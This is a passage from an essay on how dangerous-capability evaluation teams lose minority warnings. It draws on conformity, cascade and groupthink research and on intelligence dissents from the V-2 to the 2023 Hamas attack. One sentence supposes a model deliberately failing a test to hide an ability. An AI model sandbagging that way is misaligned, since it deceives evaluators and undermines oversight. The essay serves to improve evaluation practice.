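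One truthful ally cut the errors to a quarter of their usual level. Even an ally who was more wrong than the majority helped, reducing the errors to 9%, because the others were no longer unanimous against the student. If the ally later joined the majority, the student conformed about as often as if there had never been an ally. If the ally left the room instead, some of the benefit remained.

These findings have held up fairly well. In *The power of social influence* (2023), Franzen and Mader cite an analysis of 44 close replications with an average error rate of 25%. In their own experiment in Bern the rate was 33%, and it fell to 25% when they paid for correct answers. They also describe a smaller study by Baron and colleagues in which 90 people had to identify suspects they had seen. Money roughly halved conformity when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard. Evaluators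 deciding whether a model can build a weapon have a hard task and a lot at stake, so the seriousness of the work may not make them independent. However, other experiments with payments have produced conflicting results.

### When following the others is reasonable

Deferring to colleagues on a hard question can also be good reasoning. In an information cascade, which Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described in 1992, each person sensibly follows the people before them, but the group fails to use most of the evidence its members hold.

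Suppose a model is as likely to have an ability as to lack it. Ten evaluators each run a private test that gives the right answer 70% of the time, and then announce in turn whether they think the model has the ability. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced goes with their own result. The first two evaluators get negative results and say no. The third gets a positive result but can infer the two negative ones, which leaves odds of:

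(3/7)² × (7/3) = 3 to 7, or a 30% chance

So the third evaluator says no too. The fourth also gets a positive result, but knows that the third would have said no whatever the test had found. The fourth therefore learns nothing from the third's verdict, faces the same odds and says no, as does everyone afterwards. If the last eight evaluators all get positive results, the team still returns ten verdicts of "no", even though the pooled results would have put the chance at 99.4%.

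The problem is worse when the danger is unlikely. If the starting probability is 10%, one positive result raises it to only about 21%, so even the first evaluator reports that the model lacks the ability. Nobody can infer anything from that verdict or any later one. All ten tests could come out positive, which would put the probability at 99.8% if the results were pooled, and the team would still unanimously report that the model lacks the ability. This happens because the evaluators exchanged yes-or-no verdicts instead of test results, even though none of them is timid or biased.

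Anderson and Holt (1997) produced cascades among paid students in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*. Each student saw one ball drawn from an unknown urn, heard the earlier guesses, and then guessed which urn it came from. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the early guesses made one possible.

The solution is for evaluators to announce their evidence. In the example that starts from even odds, the fifth evaluator would then have two negative and three positive results, and would put the chance at 70%. Teams that share a table of results already do this for scores. They are less likely to share an evaluator's impression that the model came close or stopped trying, which may be the only evidence a lone dissenter has.

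### Groupthink

Groupthink is the best-known explanation for bad group decisions, but it has the weakest experimental support. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the psychologist Irving Janis examined disasters such as the failed American invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. He argued that members of a close-knit group can want agreement so much that they stop examining alternatives. They keep their doubts to themselves, take silence for consent and put pressure on anyone who objects. According to the theory, this is most likely when a cohesive group is cut off from outsiders and its leader makes their own preference clear.

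Janis knew how each decision had turned out before looking for the symptoms, and many successful decisions may have had them too. Flowers (1977) ran an early laboratory test that varied how cohesive the teams were and whether their leaders were trained to be open or directive. Teams with open leaders proposed more solutions and discussed more of the facts, as Janis would have expected, but cohesion made no difference. In *Beyond Fiasco* (1993), Aldag and Fuller reviewed the research and found little support for the theory as a whole.

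Cohesion may even help a group use what only one member knows. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had groups of three solve a murder mystery. When everyone had the same clues, groups of strangers did best. When each member had clues that nobody else had seen, groups containing people who already knew each other did better, because they pooled what they knew, while strangers tended to just add up their opinions. A manager worried about losing a warning therefore has little reason to break up a friendly team, and more reason to keep the leader from speaking first.

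### How a minority gets a hearing

The French social psychologist Serge Moscovici reversed Asch's experiment to test whether a minority could sway a majority. In *Influence of a Consistent Minority on the Responses of a Majority in a Color Perception Task* (1969), Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux showed 36 blue slides to groups of six, two of whom were working for the experimenters. When those two called every slide green, the other four said "green" 8.42% of the time. When the two called only two-thirds of the slides green, the others said "green" 1.25% of the time. People who had heard no such minority said it 0.25% of the time.

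The effect is real but small. More than nine answers in ten did not change, and Asch's majorities were over four times as persuasive. The effect also took two people to produce. But when Moscovici and colleagues later asked participants to sort ambiguous shades of blue and green, those who had heard the consistent minority called more of the shades green. Even people who had never said "green" aloud did so, which suggests that a dissenter may shift colleagues' private opinions without seeing any change in what they say.

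The consistent minority was also wrong about every slide. Consistency persuades people whether or not the claim is true, so an evaluation team should not treat a colleague's persistence as evidence. A dissenter can still use this finding honestly by describing the same observation and asking for the same test each time, while revising their probability estimate as results come in.

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, argued that a minority is useful even when it persuades nobody. In a 1985 experiment by Nemeth and Kwan, participants saw blue slides and heard someone call them green. Some believed most people saw the slides as green, and others believed only a few did. The second group later came up with more associations with the words "blue" and "green", and more original ones. On Nemeth's account, people who disagree with a majority mostly ask whether the majority is right, whereas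 people who hear an odd minority view look at the problem itself from several directions.

That suggests even a mistaken warning about a model may help, because colleagues trying to refute it may notice a broken tool or a badly chosen task. But producing unusual word associations is very different from judging a model correctly, and other experiments suggest that disagreement alone does not uncover the facts. Stasser and Titus gave some groups information designed to split them between two inferior candidates, hoping that the argument would bring out A's merits. Those groups chose A only 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups whose information favoured a single rival, although the difference could be chance.

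### Appointed critics and sincere ones

A manager who wants disagreement but has few sincere dissenters might appoint a devil's advocate, as some intelligence services have done. Research findings on whether this helps seem to conflict.

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, gave groups of four business students a company's problem to solve. Some groups discussed the case until they agreed. In the devil's advocacy groups, two members wrote a recommendation with its assumptions and the other two attacked it, and they repeated this until all four could accept the result. Outside judges rated the recommendations from devil's advocacy more highly, but members of the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more eager to work together again. A 1989 study led by Schweiger found the same advantage in quality among working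 managers. Schwenk (1990) pooled the existing experiments and found that people also made better decisions with a devil's advocate than when they received only an expert's recommendation.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, compared groups in which one member sincerely held a minority view with groups in which a member argued for it because the experimenters had assigned the role. The groups with a sincere dissenter produced more solutions, and better ones. In a related study that year, Nemeth and colleagues found that people who heard a devil's advocate tended to think up further arguments for what they already believed. Artner, Girven and Bruce's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a review for the US intelligence agencies, concluded from the academic studies that a devil's advocate does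 not necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions, and sometimes leaves them more confident in their original view.

These results are compatible because Schweiger's groups show that devil's advocacy can be better than no organised criticism, while Nemeth's show that it can be worse than a real dissenter. The procedures also had little in common. Schweiger's critics worked in pairs on a written plan, and their colleagues could not finish until they had answered the criticism. Colleagues can more easily ignore an advocate who only speaks up in a meeting. They also know that the advocate would have argued just as hard for a false claim, so the advocate's effort is not evidence of whether the claim is true. A sincere dissenter risks looking foolish, which gives colleagues some reason to think the objection has a basis.

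In a business case everybody has the same papers, so a critic needs only to read them more sceptically, but in a hidden profile the critic may not have the crucial fact. Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of group decisions by board members*, tested two procedures on groups of three choosing among job candidates. Some groups drew cards to decide who would speak for which candidate, and others filled in a table of strengths and weaknesses. Three of the 21 groups that used a procedure chose the best candidate, compared with five of the 21 that used none. Members who had used a procedure were still more convinced that they had weighed the pros and cons.

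An earlier study cited by Coffeng and colleagues found that assigned advocacy brought out more unshared facts without improving decisions. But Nicholson and colleagues describe an experiment by Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) in which devil's advocacy improved decisions in hidden-profile groups, though it also increased personal friction. Coffeng and colleagues consider the sample too small for firm conclusions.

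An evaluation team might well appoint two people to attack a draft conclusion that rules out a dangerous capability, and require written answers to their objections before anyone signs it. These critics could find an untested assumption or a conclusion that goes beyond the data, but they could not report what a colleague saw when a model nearly finished the hardest step. If that colleague is on the team, appointing someone else to argue the case is a poor substitute for asking them, and it may leave everyone believing they have already heard the other side.

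### From students to evaluation teams

Most participants in these experiments were students who would never see each other again, discussing fictional candidates, but professionals have done about as badly. Coffeng and colleagues studied groups made up of 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations, who make decisions of this sort for a living. When eight other board members saw the complete information, all eight picked the best candidate. When the information was divided among group members, only 8 of the 42 groups that reached a decision picked that candidate, a success rate about as low as the students'. Their confidence had no significant relation to whether they were right. The blog post *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively* describes the same pattern among medical decision-makers, who spent more time on shared facts and made less accurate diagnoses as a result.

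Experience does not seem to protect a group against this failure. But the experiments leave out much of what evaluators can do. The board members had half an hour in total, had to hand back their information sheets before the discussion, and could not gather new information. An evaluation team can reopen the transcript and rerun the test, and it can sometimes settle a question by demonstration. If one member produces a working exploit, the others do not have to trust that member's judgement or agree on how to interpret it. The textbook chapter *Shared Information Bias* reports an argument that the bias towards shared facts is strongest on ambiguous questions of judgement, where groups aim for agreement because they can't recognise a correct answer. A warning that comes with a reproducible run should therefore survive much better than one that rests on a feeling about where the trend is going.

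Unlike Asch's students, members of a company's evaluation team may need good reviews from the people they contradict. Their interests may also conflict, since some of them will have promised a launch date. *Too Much Trust in Group Decisions* compared groups with information markets on hidden profiles and found that groups did better when members had no conflicts of interest, while markets did better when they had them. Participants trusted groups more than markets to uncover the answer.

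Nobody has run a hidden-profile experiment on people who evaluate AI models for dangerous capabilities. It is safest to assume that their teams also lose observations that only one member holds, though nobody knows how many. Teams could find out with little effort by giving several members different parts of an old evaluation whose answer has since become clear.

### Keeping some people on the unpopular hypothesis

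Most members of a team may still think the warning is wrong after they have heard and understood it. Philosophers of science have asked whether someone should keep working on it anyway.

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), Philip Kitcher argued that what is best for a research community can differ from what each member would choose by asking which approach is most promising. Suppose ten researchers can choose between two approaches to a problem. The popular approach has a 62% chance of success with all ten working on it and 60% with eight, because the last two add little. The unpopular approach has a 15% chance with two people. If the approaches succeed or fail independently, splitting the researchers eight and two gives a 66% chance that at least one works:

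1 − (0.40 × 0.85) = 0.66

Ambition can produce such a split without anyone planning it. If the members of a successful group share the credit equally, each of the ten on the popular approach can expect 6.2% of the total credit. If two of them switch, everyone on either approach can expect 7.5%. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) objected that this division depends on researchers knowing how likely each approach is to succeed and what everyone else is working on, and that they rarely know either. The incentive is also weaker in an evaluation team, where a person who spends a fortnight on a false lead may have nothing to show for it, so a manager would usually have to assign the time.

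Kevin Zollman used computer models to study how a community can abandon a good idea too early. In these models, researchers choose between an established treatment whose success rate they know and a new one that is slightly better, though they don't know it. Each uses whichever treatment currently looks better and sees the results of the colleagues they are connected to. If everyone sees everything, a run of bad luck with the new treatment can make them all abandon it at once, and then nobody produces the evidence that would correct the mistake. Communities with fewer connections are slower to agree but more often right, because some members don't see the bad results and keep using the new treatment.

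*The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) adds that stubborn researchers can have the same effect even when everyone sees all the results. But if researchers are stubborn and also communicate poorly, the community may take far too long to agree. Zollman's example is the bacterial theory of stomach ulcers, which most researchers dropped after a large study in 1954 found no bacteria. Marshall and Warren revived the theory in the 1980s, and it proved correct.

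*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's models and found that limiting communication helps only when the problem is hard: the community is small, each experiment yields little data, and the options are close together. Otherwise it mostly causes delay. An evaluation team is small and often has little data, so its problem may be hard in this sense. It also shares the feature that drives Zollman's result, since a team that stops trying to elicit an ability stops producing evidence about it. But the team usually has weeks, while Zollman's simulated scientists can go on for thousands of rounds. A useful compromise would let one or two people keep trying to elicit the ability for a fixed period, as long as the tests they propose are worth running.

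Team members can still share what they find. In an experiment described in *The Surprising Downside of Collaboration in Problem-Solving*, teams had 25 minutes to work out the details of an imaginary terrorist plot. The most tightly connected teams gathered 5% more information because their members repeated fewer of each other's searches. The least connected teams came up with 17.5% more theories and were more likely to find the right one, because their members copied fewer of each other's mistakes. This fits the results on hidden profiles and cascades, where sharing facts early helps groups but sharing conclusions early hurts them.

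Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, apply this tradition to AI. They object to the common practice of settling disagreements among data labelers or model evaluators by majority vote or averaging, which leaves no trace of the disagreement. They argue that disagreement is most informative on complex and uncertain questions, including factual ones, whereas many developers assume it matters only on questions of taste or values and is noise on questions of fact. People who disagree look harder for evidence and examine each other's reasons more closely. Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend that developers record disagreements, think about who sees whose opinion and when, and have people exchange their reasons as well as their verdicts.

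Fazelpour and Fleisher's case for protecting disagreement rests on philosophy and on research about other kinds of groups. Their main examples concern tasks such as labelling hate speech, where some people know more from personal experience. A dissenting evaluator may have no comparable advantage. Fazelpour and Fleisher accept that only relevant disagreement deserves protection, and they also treat a well-informed colleague's disagreement as in itself a reason to be less confident. In a team of ten, nine should therefore lower their confidence somewhat when the tenth dissents. The tenth has nine such reasons to be less confident, though they count for less if the nine all relied on the same test.

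## When have minority warnings about a capability been right, and when wrong?

Psychologists who study group judgement usually know the right answer before the experiment starts, but intelligence analysts don't, and sometimes only a war shows which of them were right. In five cases between 1943 and 2023, a few officials or advisers disagreed with most of their colleagues about what an adversary could do or was preparing to do. Some were more alarmed than the majority and others less, and they were not always right.

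### The V-2 rocket, 1943 to 1944

In October 1942, German engineers at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast, fired the rocket later known as the V-2. It rose more than fifty miles and came down about 120 miles away. *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of Britain's official war history, describes how slowly the news reached London. An anonymous letter had mentioned both rockets and Peenemünde in 1939, but it covered so many secret projects that some people took it for a hoax. Agents began to report rocket trials only in late 1942.

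In April 1943 intelligence officers at the War Office took these reports to senior commanders. The paper that followed included technical advisers' guess that the rocket was 95 feet long and weighed nine and a half tons, with a warhead of one and a quarter tons. The real V-2 was about 46 feet long and weighed nearly 13 tons, with a warhead of just under a ton. The warhead guess was close largely by luck, since the advisers seem to have assumed the wrong kind of fuel.

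Later estimates were worse. In May Duncan Sandys, the junior minister the government had put in charge of the investigation, reported that the rocket might weigh 70 tons and carry a warhead of up to ten tons. British experts knew little about liquid fuels and mostly assumed that the Germans were using cordite, a solid propellant, so their calculations were wrong. The Ministry of Home Security calculated that one such rocket hitting London every hour for a month could in theory kill 108,000 people. By early autumn officials had plans to move 120,000 people out of London and three towns on the south coast. V-2s eventually killed about 2,700 people in Britain.

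In June 1943 Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, used the rocket's supposed size as an argument against its existence. He told the Defence Committee that the Germans were unlikely to spend so much effort on such an unwieldy weapon. Aerial photographs showed what looked like rockets at Peenemünde, but because they lay in the open without camouflage, Cherwell suspected a hoax meant to distract the British from something else, possibly a flying bomb.

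Sandys replied that such a hoax would be absurd, because it would invite the British to bomb a valuable research station. This was a good answer only if the station was valuable, and R. V. Jones, the physicist responsible for scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, had evidence that it was. His postwar lecture *Scientific Intelligence* (Jones, 1947) describes a circular in which a German clerk told experimental stations how to apply for petrol coupons. The address list seemed to be in order of importance, and Peenemünde came above stations that the British already knew were important. The clerk could hardly have expected the British to read the circular, so it was unlikely to be part of a hoax.

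The committee sided with Sandys and Jones, and on 17 August nearly 600 bombers attacked Peenemünde. The raid, production failures and a fault that made the rocket break up in the air all helped to delay it. In October Cherwell still predicted that the rocket would turn out to be "a mare's nest", but the committee ordered further countermeasures.

Cherwell had a better case than the outcome suggests. A sixty-ton rocket would have been a strange weapon to build, and the Germans were working on a flying bomb. But he treated his colleagues' description of the rocket as part of the claim that it existed, so when the description looked absurd, he rejected both. Walker (1967), in *The Mare's Nest by David Irving*, blamed Cherwell's jealousy of Sandys. That charge comes from Irving, whom an English judge later found to have distorted historical evidence. In any case, Cherwell's colleagues could answer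 his argument without knowing his motives.

Jones's own record is more mixed than the lecture suggests. He recalled that British rocket experts had predicted a weight of 80 tons and a 10-ton warhead, while his section predicted 12 tons and 1 ton. That was true by August 1944, but in June 1943 air scientific intelligence had put the weight at 40 to 80 tons, according to the National Archives' *An extract from Air Scientific Intelligence Interim Report on German Long-range Rockets* (1943). *The Long-Range Rocket*, a later chapter of the official history, reports that Jones still thought in July 1944 that the warhead might weigh three to seven tons.

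Jones reached the right figures on 10 August 1944. By then the British had wreckage from a rocket that had landed in Sweden, fragments and reports from the Polish resistance, and captured documents. Above all, they had realised that the rocket might burn its fuel with liquid oxygen. Goodchild (2013) observes in *R. V. Jones and the Birth of Scientific Intelligence* that histories of this work have relied almost entirely on Jones's memories. The documentary record shows that Jones foresaw less than his memories suggest, and that he kept looking for evidence and changed the figure when it arrived.

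Jones also complained that the War Office had caused trouble by "barking too soon", before anyone knew enough to act. The official history treats the War Office's decision as equally legitimate, and the early alarm did lead to Sandys's appointment, which led to the raid. But because the rocket's weight had been exaggerated, scientists also became convinced that it had to be launched from some kind of giant mortar, and intelligence staff wasted much effort looking for one.

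The British disagreed once more about the threat before the first rocket fell on London. On 6 September 1944 the Vice-Chiefs of Staff, the deputies to Britain's military heads, concluded that the city no longer needed to expect rocket attacks, because Allied armies were overrunning the launching areas in France and Belgium. The next evening, as *Lost In Space* recounts, Sandys announced that the Battle of London was over. An intelligence officer at the air defence headquarters had already objected that the rocket had the range to reach London from the western Netherlands. Nobody had found launching sites there, but the officer pointed out that they were inconspicuous and quick to build. On 8 September a rocket fired from The Hague killed three people in Chiswick, in west London.

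### Soviet missiles in Cuba, 1962

On 10 August 1962, John McCone, the director of the CIA, told a group of senior officials that he suspected the Soviet Union would send missiles to Cuba that could strike the United States, according to *The Perils of Analysis* (Smith, 2007). His suspicion grew stronger after 29 August, when an American U-2 spy plane photographed sites for anti-aircraft missiles under construction there.

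The State Department's *Editorial Note* reproduces parts of the cables McCone sent to his deputy over the next few weeks. On 7 September he called his view a "hunch" and asked for frequent reconnaissance flights. On 10 September he argued that such costly air defences were hard to explain unless the Soviets meant to hide "some offensive capability" behind them. On 16 September he warned that the United States might be unable to detect missiles if the defences stopped its planes from flying over the island.

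Most analysts disagreed. On 19 September the intelligence agencies issued a coordinated estimate, SNIE 85-3-62, which judged that the Soviet Union was arming Cuba mainly to protect Fidel Castro's government. They accepted that medium-range missiles in Cuba would bring a considerable military advantage, but thought sending them would involve far more risk than Soviet leaders had so far been willing to take. McCone cabled the next day that the Soviets might take "unexpected risks" to gain a base they could use as a bargaining chip elsewhere.

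Sherman Kent, whose office drafted the estimate, defended it in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964), an article for other intelligence officers. He wrote that the analysts had no direct evidence of missiles, so they relied on how cautiously the Soviet Union had behaved in earlier crises. The CIA's inspector general later found eight reports, out of a thousand or more, that might have referred to the missiles. Kent thought that at most two or three of them should have made anyone stop and think, and none of those had arrived by 19 September.

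McCone's staff put his concerns to the analysts, who considered and rejected them, so he did not get the estimate he wanted. But as director he could press for more flights, and on 14 October a U-2 photographed the missile sites. The CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* credits the discovery entirely to McCone's decision to ignore his analysts' advice. Few dissenters are in a position to press for reconnaissance flights, so his success is weak evidence of how a junior analyst with the same hunch would have fared.

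McCone's argument was also weaker than his conclusion. Anti-aircraft missiles can protect an island from bombing and invasion as well as from reconnaissance flights, so the United States would have expected to see them in Cuba even if the majority was right. Smith cites one group of scholars who conclude that McCone's dissent holds no interesting general lesson. The majority may even have understood better than McCone why the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was arming Cuba, although they misjudged how far he would go. Smith, drawing on the historian John Lewis Gaddis, writes that Khrushchev's main worry was an American invasion of Cuba and that the strategic value of the nuclear missiles was secondary.

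Kent concluded that his analysts had missed the decision because they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". Smith more specifically criticizes the analysts for assuming that Moscow understood how angry Americans were about Castro. Nothing in Kent's account suggests that anyone tested this assumption.

Kent also warned against always predicting the worst. If analysts list every terrible thing an enemy might do, their readers will either stop listening or panic. This is a fair defence of the estimate, since the evidence in September did not justify saying that missiles were probably on their way. But McCone was also asking for photographs, and that request required much less evidence.

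### Team B, 1976

In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, allowed panels of outside experts to examine the same secret evidence as the government's own analysts. Critics had been complaining that official estimates played down Soviet ambitions. The best-known panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, came to be called Team B. The organisers had picked its members because they already took a darker view of the Soviet Union than the official analysts did.

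The official analysts generally thought the Soviet Union wanted at least to match American nuclear strength, but doubted it could expect to win a nuclear war. Team B argued Soviet leaders were seeking superiority and the ability to fight and win such a war. In its report, Team B accused the analysts of assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. Kent's analysts had arguably made that mistake over Cuba, and some people still defend this part of Team B's criticism.

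Team B's reasoning about weapons was much worse. American missile submarines relied on staying hidden, and navies mainly hunted submarines by listening for them. Team B found no evidence that the Soviet Union had deployed a system for finding them by other means. The panel found this hard to understand because Moscow had put so much effort into research, and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed some such systems. Evidence of a deployed system would also have supported the panel's view, so it is hard to see what evidence could have counted against it.

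The Soviet navy fitted some submarines with sensors for detecting another submarine's wake, but no evidence has emerged that it could reliably find the American missile fleet. Team B also made a testable prediction that the Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. *Team B: The Trillion-Dollar Experiment* (Anne Hessing Cahn, 1993) put the actual number at 235.

Missing evidence can be consistent with concealment. The air defence officer in September 1944 was right to give little weight to the failure to find launching sites in the Netherlands, because the officer already knew that the rocket existed and how far it could fly, and had good reason to think that photographs would not show the sites. Team B had no comparable evidence that a working submarine detector existed, but it still used the failed search for one to support its suspicion.

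Jones had faced a similar problem when trying to establish whether Germany was building an atomic bomb. He called proving that an enemy is doing nothing one of the hardest tasks in intelligence, because it requires a very thorough search. The British did find some early German work, which led them to attack heavy-water production in Norway, but German scientists had decided that a bomb was impracticable and did little more. A suspicious analyst could have wrongly attributed the lack of further evidence to good German security.

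Bush gave Team B full access to the evidence and a formal hearing, more than most dissenters receive. Official estimates became more pessimistic that year, and some of the panel's conclusions leaked to the press. Team B's members sincerely believed what they argued, but that did not make their inferences about submarines any better.

### Iraq's aluminium tubes, 2002

In October 2002, five months before the invasion of Iraq, US intelligence agencies issued an estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. Most judged that Iraq had restarted its effort to build a nuclear weapon. An important piece of evidence was Iraq's attempt to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, which CIA analysts thought were for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium.

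The estimate included two dissents. The Department of Energy, whose laboratories had centrifuge experts, thought the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, although it agreed on other grounds that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. The State Department's small Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) accepted that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons but did not find a "compelling case" that Iraq had a comprehensive programme to acquire them. It thought the tubes were most likely for artillery rockets.

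The dissenters could point out that the tubes had the same dimensions as those in a rocket Iraq already made, and that their walls were thicker than a good centrifuge needed. Iraq was also ordering them in very large numbers and making little effort to hide the purchase. CIA analysts replied that Iraq had specified the tubes more precisely than a rocket would require. In early 2003 UN inspectors visited the factory that made the rockets and studied its records. Shortly before the invasion, they reported that they had found no evidence that the tubes were for anything other than rockets.

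After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched for the weapons, found no sign that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme after 1991. It too concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee criticised most of the agencies severely but endorsed INR's dissent.

Neither dissenting agency was right about everything. The Department of Energy was wrong about the nuclear programme as a whole, and INR shared the majority's belief that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Jack Davis, a veteran CIA analyst, discussed the majority's mistake in an essay that Bruce (2016) reprinted in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis*. Davis reports that one of the CIA's weapons specialists admitted to assuming that Iraq had such weapons and examining each item of evidence on that assumption. He also notes that Saddam deliberately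 left it unclear whether Iraq had them, because he feared what Iran might do if it knew he had none.

The classified estimate named both dissenting agencies and gave their reasons. The version the government published the same month said only that some specialists disagreed about the tubes, so its readers could not tell that the doubters included the government's own centrifuge experts.

In this case the minority was the less alarmed side. A team that gives special protection only to warnings of danger would not have protected INR's view, although that view was just as unpopular and open to testing. Evaluators who think their colleagues are exaggerating a model's abilities should be able to get the same hearing as those who warn of danger.

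### Hamas's attack plan, 2023

More than a year before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Israeli intelligence obtained a plan for such an attack. The document was about 40 pages long, and Israeli officers called it "Jericho Wall". It described a large assault from Gaza that would begin with rockets, knock out cameras and automatic guns along the border, and send gunmen into Israeli towns and military bases. Most officials who knew of the plan thought it was beyond Hamas's abilities and believed Hamas did not want a war.

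In July 2023 an experienced analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, emailed colleagues about a recent Hamas training exercise, according to *Israel Knew Hamas's Attack Plan More Than a Year Ago* (Ronen Bergman and Adam Goldman, *New York Times*, 2023). Hamas fighters had practised shooting down aircraft and seizing a kibbutz and a military base, and had used the same verse from the Quran that appeared at the top of Hamas's attack plan. The analyst concluded that Hamas was rehearsing that plan, and that the plan was meant to start a war.

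A colonel in the division responsible for Gaza praised the analysis but called the scenario imaginary and suggested waiting patiently. The analyst objected, and some colleagues agreed, but the warning did not change the official assessment. On 7 October Hamas followed much of the plan. Its fighters and their allies killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages.

The match between the exercise and the plan was strong evidence that Hamas took the plan seriously. It was weaker evidence that an attack was coming, because armed forces rehearse many plans that they never carry out. Neither the plan nor the analyst gave a date. The colonel doubted whether Hamas could do what it was practising, and an exercise that went well should at least have led officers to reconsider that doubt. Waiting would have been easier to defend if they had agreed on what evidence they were waiting for.

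### Warnings that nobody remembers

The dissenters in these cases were right more often than not, but the cases are weak evidence of how often dissenters are right in general, because people remember them for how they ended. After a disaster, investigators search the files for anyone who predicted it, but when a predicted attack never comes, there is usually no investigation and the warning stays in the files.

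Suppose analysts raise 100 minority warnings and five of them are true. If all five become famous, but only two of the 95 false ones do, a historian studying the famous cases would find the minority right five times out of seven. A manager who relied on that history would expect dissenters to be right about 70% of the time, when they are right 5% of the time. These numbers are invented, but nobody can replace them with real ones unless agencies also count the warnings that proved false.

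The records of famous successes contain a few forgotten errors, including one by a lone expert who disagreed with ten colleagues. In the autumn of 1943, a British fuel expert returned from the United States with news of rockets that pumped liquid fuel into their engines. Ten members of a committee of eleven then agreed that a single-stage rocket could carry a warhead of one to five tons for 200 miles. The eleventh, A. D. Crow, who was in charge of Britain's own rocket development, rejected the figures and thought that the Germans would need a rocket with several stages. The ten were closer to the truth, because the V-2 had one stage and could carry its one-ton warhead about 200 miles.

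Jones also recalled a speech by Hitler in September 1939 that alarmed the British government because it seemed to announce a secret weapon. Hitler was talking about the German air force, but a translator had made a mistake. People then came forward with information about secret weapons, much of it useless, but the anonymous letter that mentioned Peenemünde also appeared in those weeks.

A dissenter's past success is also an unreliable guide. Davis twice won recognition at the CIA for predicting a military coup, and each time he went on to predict when the soldiers would hand power back to civilians. He was wrong by twelve years in one case and by more than twenty in the other. INR is well regarded for its work on the Vietnam War and Iraq, but it did not foresee the scale of the 1968 Tet Offensive. In 2022 it correctly expected Ukrainians to resist a Russian invasion fiercely, but like everyone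 else it overestimated the Russian army.

Knowing the outcome also makes the evidence look clearer than it was. Kent wrote that the reports from Cuba contained something to support or destroy almost any theory. Someone who knows about the missiles can pick out the few reports that mattered, but in September 1962 the analysts had to read them alongside many others that were wrong. A fair test of a dissenter's reasoning would use only what the dissenter knew at the time and apply the same standard to people whose warnings proved false.

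### What made some dissents better than others

A good dissent gives colleagues a way to test it, whether or not it turns out to be right. McCone reached the correct conclusion from weak evidence, while Cherwell reached the wrong one from a sensible doubt about the size of the rocket. The table compares the main dissents by what the people involved could have known at the time.

| Dissent | Could events prove it wrong? | Was the evidence surprising if the majority was right? | What could officials check? | Result |
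|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherwell on the V-2 | Yes, but perhaps only when a rocket landed | No, real rockets can also lie in the open | Whether Peenemünde was a real research station | Wrong |
| McCone on Cuba | Yes | No, air defences also deter an invasion | Photographs from more flights | Right |
| Team B on submarine detection | Hardly | No | Nothing specific | No good evidence since |
| Energy and INR on the tubes | Yes | Yes, the size and the open purchase | Iraq's rocket factory | Right |
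| Israeli analyst on Hamas | Partly, as there was no date | Yes, if the plan was only a fantasy | Further training and preparations | Right |

Five cases cannot prove that dissents with these features are more likely to be true, but they do show why such dissents are easier to deal with. Inspectors could tell which factory to visit from the claim that Iraq wanted the tubes for a particular kind of rocket. Commanders could tell from the 1944 objection about the Netherlands where an attack could still come from. By contrast, the prediction that the V-2 threat would look illusory after the war could be tested only once the war was over, too late for anyone deciding how to defend London.

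A dissenter's evidence is most useful when it would look different if the majority were right. The petrol circular was evidence of this kind for Peenemünde, because a fake research station had no obvious reason to rank so high on a clerk's list. Cherwell wrongly took visible rockets as a sign of a possible hoax, and Team B made the opposite mistake when it took the lack of a visible detector as a sign that one might exist. Deception does happen, as when Egypt fooled Israeli and American intelligence before the 1973 war, but someone who suspects it should name a trace that the deceiver would find hard to fake or hide. An evaluator who suspects that a model is deliberately failing a test should do the same, because the failure alone doesn't show that the model is hiding the ability.

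A dissenter can ask for evidence that someone could collect. McCone's request for reconnaissance flights was valuable even to colleagues who thought he was wrong, because the photographs could have supported their view. Sandys had exaggerated the size of the German rocket, but he too asked for evidence when he was unsure. In August 1943 there were unexplained concrete platforms near Wissant, on the French coast. *Extracts from the report by Duncan Sandys on German long-range rocket development* (Sandys, 1943) said there was no conclusive evidence linking them to the rocket. Sandys advised against bombing the platforms until weapons appeared there, and asked for constant aerial reconnaissance in the meantime. He recommended attacking Watten, where the evidence was stronger, and that site did turn out to be part of the rocket programme.

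The majority should be just as specific about what would change its mind. Davis recounts how a supervisor explained the CIA's failure to predict the 1973 war, in which Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. The supervisor's analysts knew that war was possible but decided not to panic until they saw a certain sign. When it appeared, they waited for a second, and then a third. By the time they saw the third, the war had started. If they had fixed a reopening condition in advance, a colleague who was worried about war could have held them to the first sign.

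## How do intelligence agencies keep disagreement in an estimate, and do their methods work?

US intelligence agencies print dissents beside the majority's judgement, sometimes assign an office to argue against the prevailing view, and train analysts to work through rival explanations in writing. Officials adopted or extended many of these methods after failures such as the October 1973 war and the 2002 Iraq estimate. The agencies have long experience with these methods, but little evidence that they make estimates more accurate.

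### From footnotes to the main text

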